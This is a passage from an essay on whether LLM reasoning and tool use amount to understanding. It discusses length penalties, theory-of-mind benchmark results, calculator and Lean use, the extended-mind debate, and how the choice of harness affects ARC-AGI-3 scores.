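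where L is the number of tokens and λ is a small constant. Writing more then pays only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than the extra tokens cost. Suppose λ is 0.00002 and a long chain of thought adds 5,000 tokens, so that it costs 0.10.

| Problem | Chance of success, short | Chance of success, long | Gain | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 99% | 0.01 | Short |
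| Hard | 20% | 70% | 0.50 | Long |
| Nearly hopeless | 1% | 4% | 0.03 | Short |

A developer can also state an effort level in the prompt and use a smaller λ for higher levels, so that one network learns to respond differently at each level. The last row shows that, as a side effect, the model learns to give up early on the hardest problems.

### Too much thinking and too little

Reasoning models have sometimes written too much and sometimes too little. In the puzzle experiments of Shojaee and colleagues, they used extra tokens on the easiest puzzles for no benefit, but wrote less as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed. A penalty for length could explain why they wrote less, but so could the models misjudging how much they were allowed to write.

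In a March 2026 preprint, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues tested whether longer deliberation helps with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. They gave nine models three multiple-choice tests. HiToM uses stories in which people move objects and sometimes lie. Its questions range from where an object really is to what one person thinks another thinks, up to four levels deep. ToMATO is based on conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The Qwen3 results are the most useful for comparing fast and slow responses because Qwen3 uses the same weights in both modes.

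| Test | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3-32B, direct | Qwen3-32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 55.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| ToMBench | 67.4% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 77.5% |

Reasoning helped both models on ToMBench, hurt both on ToMATO, and helped only the larger one on HiToM. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8 per cent on HiToM at the lowest effort setting and 69.3 per cent at the highest. DeepSeek's R1 made most of its HiToM errors in answers of around 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues conclude that prolonged deliberation hurts performance on complex social questions. They argue that a model can check its intermediate steps in mathematics, but that in social reasoning further deliberation may lead it to abandon a correct first impression.

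A limit on output length could be a simpler explanation for some of this. The researchers capped each model's output at 2,048 tokens wherever they could set a limit. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 8,200 characters, close to where R1's errors cluster. Many of those errors could be answers cut off before the model reached a conclusion. The limit may also have affected o3, since higher effort uses more tokens.

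The researchers also ended Qwen3-8B's chain of thought after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, which raised its HiToM score from 48.1 to 70.6 per cent. They take this as evidence that moderate thinking is better than unlimited thinking, but the improvement could come from making sure the model answers at all. The larger Qwen3 did best on HiToM with a limit of 2,000 tokens, barely below the overall maximum. Still, some written reasoning did help Qwen3-8B, which scored only 55.8 per cent without any chain of thought.

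Removing the answer options improved R1's score on HiToM from 54.9 to 69.1 per cent, while Qwen3-8B's score in direct mode fell slightly. Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models often searched for a justification for each option instead of following the story. People can misuse deliberation in a similar way. Leibo and colleagues describe experiments by Dan Kahan in which people read a table of data about gun control. Those who were good with numbers could use their skill to explain away a result they disliked, so thinking harder sometimes made them more biased.

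The two Qwen3-32B modes also succeeded on different questions. Of the hardest HiToM questions, both modes answered 58 correctly, only the reasoning mode got another 49, and only the direct mode got another 39. Always using the reasoning mode would therefore give 107 right answers, while choosing the better mode every time would give 146. No real switch would do that well, because that would require predicting correctly every time which mode would succeed. Part of the difference may be luck, since two attempts in the same mode can also succeed on different questions.

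Gong and colleagues then built a crude program that counts how often a model writes "wait" and makes the model answer once the count passes a threshold. This raised the HiToM score of a model with 32 billion weights from 57.1 to 70.1 per cent, but lowered another model's ToMBench score from 65.5 to 62.6 per cent. The word count is a rough sign that a chain of thought is not making progress, and nobody would say that the program counting the words is thinking.

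A model that switches between fast and slow responses on its own has a better claim to thinking in the narrow sense, which includes changing course when a line of thought fails. But it could learn to write more whenever a question contains "prove" or a long list of names, without monitoring its progress. Researchers could test for monitoring with pairs of problems that look equally hard but differ in how often the model solves them. If the model wrote more on the problems it tended to get wrong, and stopped sooner when a useful intermediate result appeared in its text, it would be adjusting the length of its response to its progress. That would be evidence of control over its thinking, even if the same network produced its fast and slow answers and neither matched a human type of processing.

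## Tool use, and which system is being judged

The program that counts how often a model writes "wait" changes the model's scores, though it is not part of the model. Many LLMs now also use calculators, search engines and proof checkers. When a model gets something right with these tools, people can disagree about whether the model understood the problem or only the combination of model and tools did.

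### A calculator call, step by step

Suppose a supplier asks a chatbot whether 3,926 crates of 58,417 screws each will cover an order for 230 million screws. A rough estimate, 4,000 × 60,000, gives 240 million, which suggests that they will. A model with access to a calculator might continue like this:

1. It writes that the estimate is too close to the target and that it needs the exact product.
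2. It picks the calculator from a list of tools in its prompt that also includes a web search.
3. It writes the call, a line such as "multiply(3926, 58417)". Ordinary software detects this line, pauses the model, runs the calculator and adds the result, 229,345,142, to the text.
4. It reads the result, in the sense that the number is now part of the input to every later forward pass.
5. It revises its plan. The crates are 654,858 screws short, so it tells the supplier to find 12 more.

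The calculator only multiplies. It could count as reasoning to turn a question about crates into a multiplication, to notice that an estimate isn't good enough, or to change the answer. If anything in the system does these things, it is the model. But the model may only have learned to call the calculator whenever a prompt contains two long numbers.

Two early systems made this cycle familiar. ReAct (2022) prompted a model to alternate written reasoning with actions such as searching Wikipedia, and added each result to the text before the model continued. In 2023, researchers at Meta built Toolformer by having a model insert tool calls into ordinary text, then training it on the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict. Chen and colleagues mention both as systems whose tools give them direct contact with the world, which matters if understanding requires the right causal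 history. That contact can be slight, since a calculator has no contact with the objects its numbers describe and a search engine mostly returns more text.

Current agents go through the cycle many times in one task. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can install and test software and troubleshoot problems that appear on the screen. Smaller models work this way too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning entry in which a small open model plays unfamiliar games by running Python code, making a move, looking at the result and repeating these steps.

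### Four levels of system

Chen and colleagues, who ask whether a system S understands a target T, distinguish four levels of S and give a human counterpart for each:

- A base system is a whole class, such as LLMs. The human counterpart is the species.
- A trained system is one particular model with its weights fixed, like the graduates of one language school.
- An embedded system is a trained model with access to resources while it works, such as tools, the internet or a person's instructions. It resembles a graduate with pencil and paper.
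- A distributed system is a model and its resources, or several models, taken as one unit. Understanding need not reside in any single part, just as a scientific community may understand something that no member fully does.

The systems reply to the Chinese Room is a claim about the last kind of system. When T is how to multiply large numbers, the answer can change with the level, as the table shows.

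| System | Ability-based account | Model-based account |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs as a class | No single answer, since models differ | No single answer |
| One model without tools | Only as far as it gets products right | Only if it contains a general method |
| The same model with a calculator | Yes, if it calls the calculator correctly | The same as without the calculator |
| Model and calculator as one unit | Yes | Yes, because the calculator contains the method |

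Two people could therefore see the same correct answer about the screws and disagree about whether "it" understands multiplication, because one means the model and the other means the unit. Commercial products make it harder to tell which system someone means, since a single name may cover several models and a router that chooses between them.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that controls which tools it can use, what it remembers and how it handles long texts. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported very different scores for the same model in two harnesses.

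ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Scores depend on how many levels a model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people who were new to the game. ARC Prize set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model scores 100 per cent if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

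| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticised this arrangement in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to make sense of the game again. It also deleted the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction, which summarises old text instead of deleting it.

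The gap therefore seems to come more from memory than from tools. ARC Prize leaves code execution and web search off unless it declares otherwise. Retained reasoning may not explain all of the gap, though. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness with reasoning effort set to "none", when there should have been little private reasoning to keep. Small differences between the rows mean little, because ARC Prize does not average scores over repeated runs.

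Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a minimal interface and its own notes, and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's memory features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the higher figure with the 7.8 per cent that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7 and 7.8 per cent.

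Neither score measures the trained model alone. Astra's weights don't change while it plays, so anything it learns about a new game has to be in its notes, the retained conversation or some other stored state. If anything understands that game after twenty moves, it is the model together with this stored state.

People keep their memories from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter gives Astra something human players also had. ARC Prize has a reasonable case for the Standard harness too, because it allows comparison between companies' models and because ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

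With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, so blind trial and error is an unlikely explanation for its success. In the Standard harness, it wrote notes in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, that the player is carrying nothing, and the direction the player is facing. ARC Prize describes such notes as compact symbolic world models. A chain of thought can have no effect on what a model does, but these notes are one of the few ways Astra's earlier conclusions can reach its next move. To confirm that Astra relied on a note, researchers would have to alter it and see whether the next move changed. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so success at them is weak evidence that Astra understands messier situations.

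### Otto's notebook and the mathematician's pencil

The question of whether Astra's notes are part of the thinker or only something it uses is a version of an older one about people. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. To visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has an ordinary memory, recalls the address and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

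Clark and Chalmers' general principle is that a process outside the head counts as part of thinking if it would count as such inside the head. Players of the video game Tetris often rotate a falling shape on the screen to find out whether it fits. Rotating it by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, compared with about 1,000 to rotate it mentally. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to call only the mental rotation thinking. Gertler notes that their argument has two parts, one about processing, which would cover a calculator someone always carries, and a more contentious one about beliefs, which covers the notebook.

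Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reply with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accept that tools affect thinking but deny that affecting a process makes something part of it. A nerve makes a muscle contract, for example, but the nerve isn't part of the muscle. To show that a notebook is part of a mind, we would first need to know what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition must involve representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. The ink in Otto's notebook fails this test because "53rd Street" gets its meaning from how English speakers use it.

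Clark says that, for the right kind of coupling, the resource must be reliably available, easy to consult, and trusted more or less automatically. Adams and Aizawa argue that a rock someone always carries would meet these conditions, though it is hard to see what information anyone could get from the rock. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher deny that the original argument commits the fallacy. They also require that the whole system take responsibility for the meaningful activity it engages in.

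Astra's notes in the Standard harness closely resemble Otto's notebook, since they are always available and preserve conclusions that would otherwise disappear. But Clark and Chalmers start with a man who already has a mind and argue that it extends to his notebook. Whether an LLM has a mind is disputed, and showing that the notes are well connected to the model cannot establish that it has one. The objection cannot settle this either. If the model's internal states have no meaning of their own, the notes fail to be part of a thinker only because there is no thinker.

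### Using a proof checker

Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the previous steps. Suppose Lean rejects line 40 of a mathematician's proof. She realises that she forgot the case where n is zero, and repairs the argument. Lean helped her produce the correct proof, but we would still credit her with understanding it, because she worked out what was wrong and how to fix it.

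A model can work this way too, by using the error message to repair the faulty line. It can also ignore the message and keep producing fresh attempts until one passes. If each attempt has a chance p of being correct and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.001 and k = 5,000, this is about 99.3 per cent. The combination of model and checker would prove the theorem almost every time, although 999 in 1,000 of the model's attempts are wrong. Lean doesn't propose proofs in this arrangement, and the model can't identify which of its proofs is right. So the final success rate measures the combination. The number of failed attempts, and whether they improve in response to errors, would be better evidence about the model itself.

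In Quanta Magazine's essay, Kambhampati says one straightforward reason the best systems work is that ordinary software guides and verifies their outputs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean in this way. A mathematician doesn't stop reasoning when she uses Lean, though Bubeck's remark that people don't use it when they reason is true of most people most of the time. Neither she nor a model can leave everything to Lean, because it cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

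### The same models with more help

In 2026, several teams gave a model more elaborate software and compared its ARC-AGI-3 score with its earlier score in ARC Prize's simple harness.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. NVIDIA put Claude Opus 5 into an agent system with lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects the model when it gets stuck. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the baseline for comparison. In its own test in July, OpenAI changed only the memory settings.

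| Model | Simple harness | With more help | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | Memory settings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 95.35% | The model writes and tests a program for each game |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 100% | Memory, supervision and a different agent system |

These results do not isolate the effect of tools. ARC Prize has not verified the 95.35 per cent, and Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. Memory settings alone nearly tripled Sol's score, so the programs may not explain the whole rise. NVIDIA warns against attributing its result to its software, and its 100 per cent comes from the public games, while the 30.2 per cent comes from a set that is not public. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, in which models failed on long problems without code, provides a more direct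 comparison.

When a model has help, a high score can also reflect the skill of the people who supplied it. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and zero on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained strategies that worked for the game its designers knew, and the model could not come up with new ones when the game changed. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use.

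Astra's work in another harness, PRO-LONG, is better evidence about the model because Astra wrote the tools itself. In a maze game with guards, ARC Prize found that Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving guards. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened. People had supplied somewhere to run code, but Astra had to work out what the programs should do. The finished programs could find a route without the model working it out, much as models that failed to list the moves in the Tower of Hanoi could write a program to produce them for 15 disks.

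### Choosing a tool and handing over the work

A suitable choice of tool can come from habit as well as from understanding. Some people take tool use as a sign of understanding because a tool has to suit a purpose, and someone who uses a calculator to settle the question about screws seems to know what the answer depends on. But Toolformer's training kept calls that made text easier to predict, and would have kept them whether or not the model represented any purpose. The inference to understanding is stronger for Astra's maze programs, since no fixed habit of calling a calculator would produce a program for patrolling guards in a game with unexplained rules.

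When a model calls a calculator, a correct product is no evidence that the model can multiply. Some people infer from this that the model lacks competence, but it doesn't follow that the model fails to understand the problem. An engineer who has forgotten long division can still know exactly which two numbers to divide and why.

Mistakes in tool use can separate these abilities better than successes. A model that calls the calculator for 7 × 8 wastes a little time, and it may be responding to the digits rather than to any difficulty. A call with the wrong input is more revealing. Suppose the model drops a digit and asks for 392 × 58,417. The calculator correctly returns 22,899,464, less than a tenth of the 240 million the model had just estimated. If the model notices the conflict, finds the missing 6 and calls the calculator again, it is using the result as evidence about the crates. If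 it instead tells the supplier that he is 207 million screws short, it has repeated the result without checking it against its estimate.
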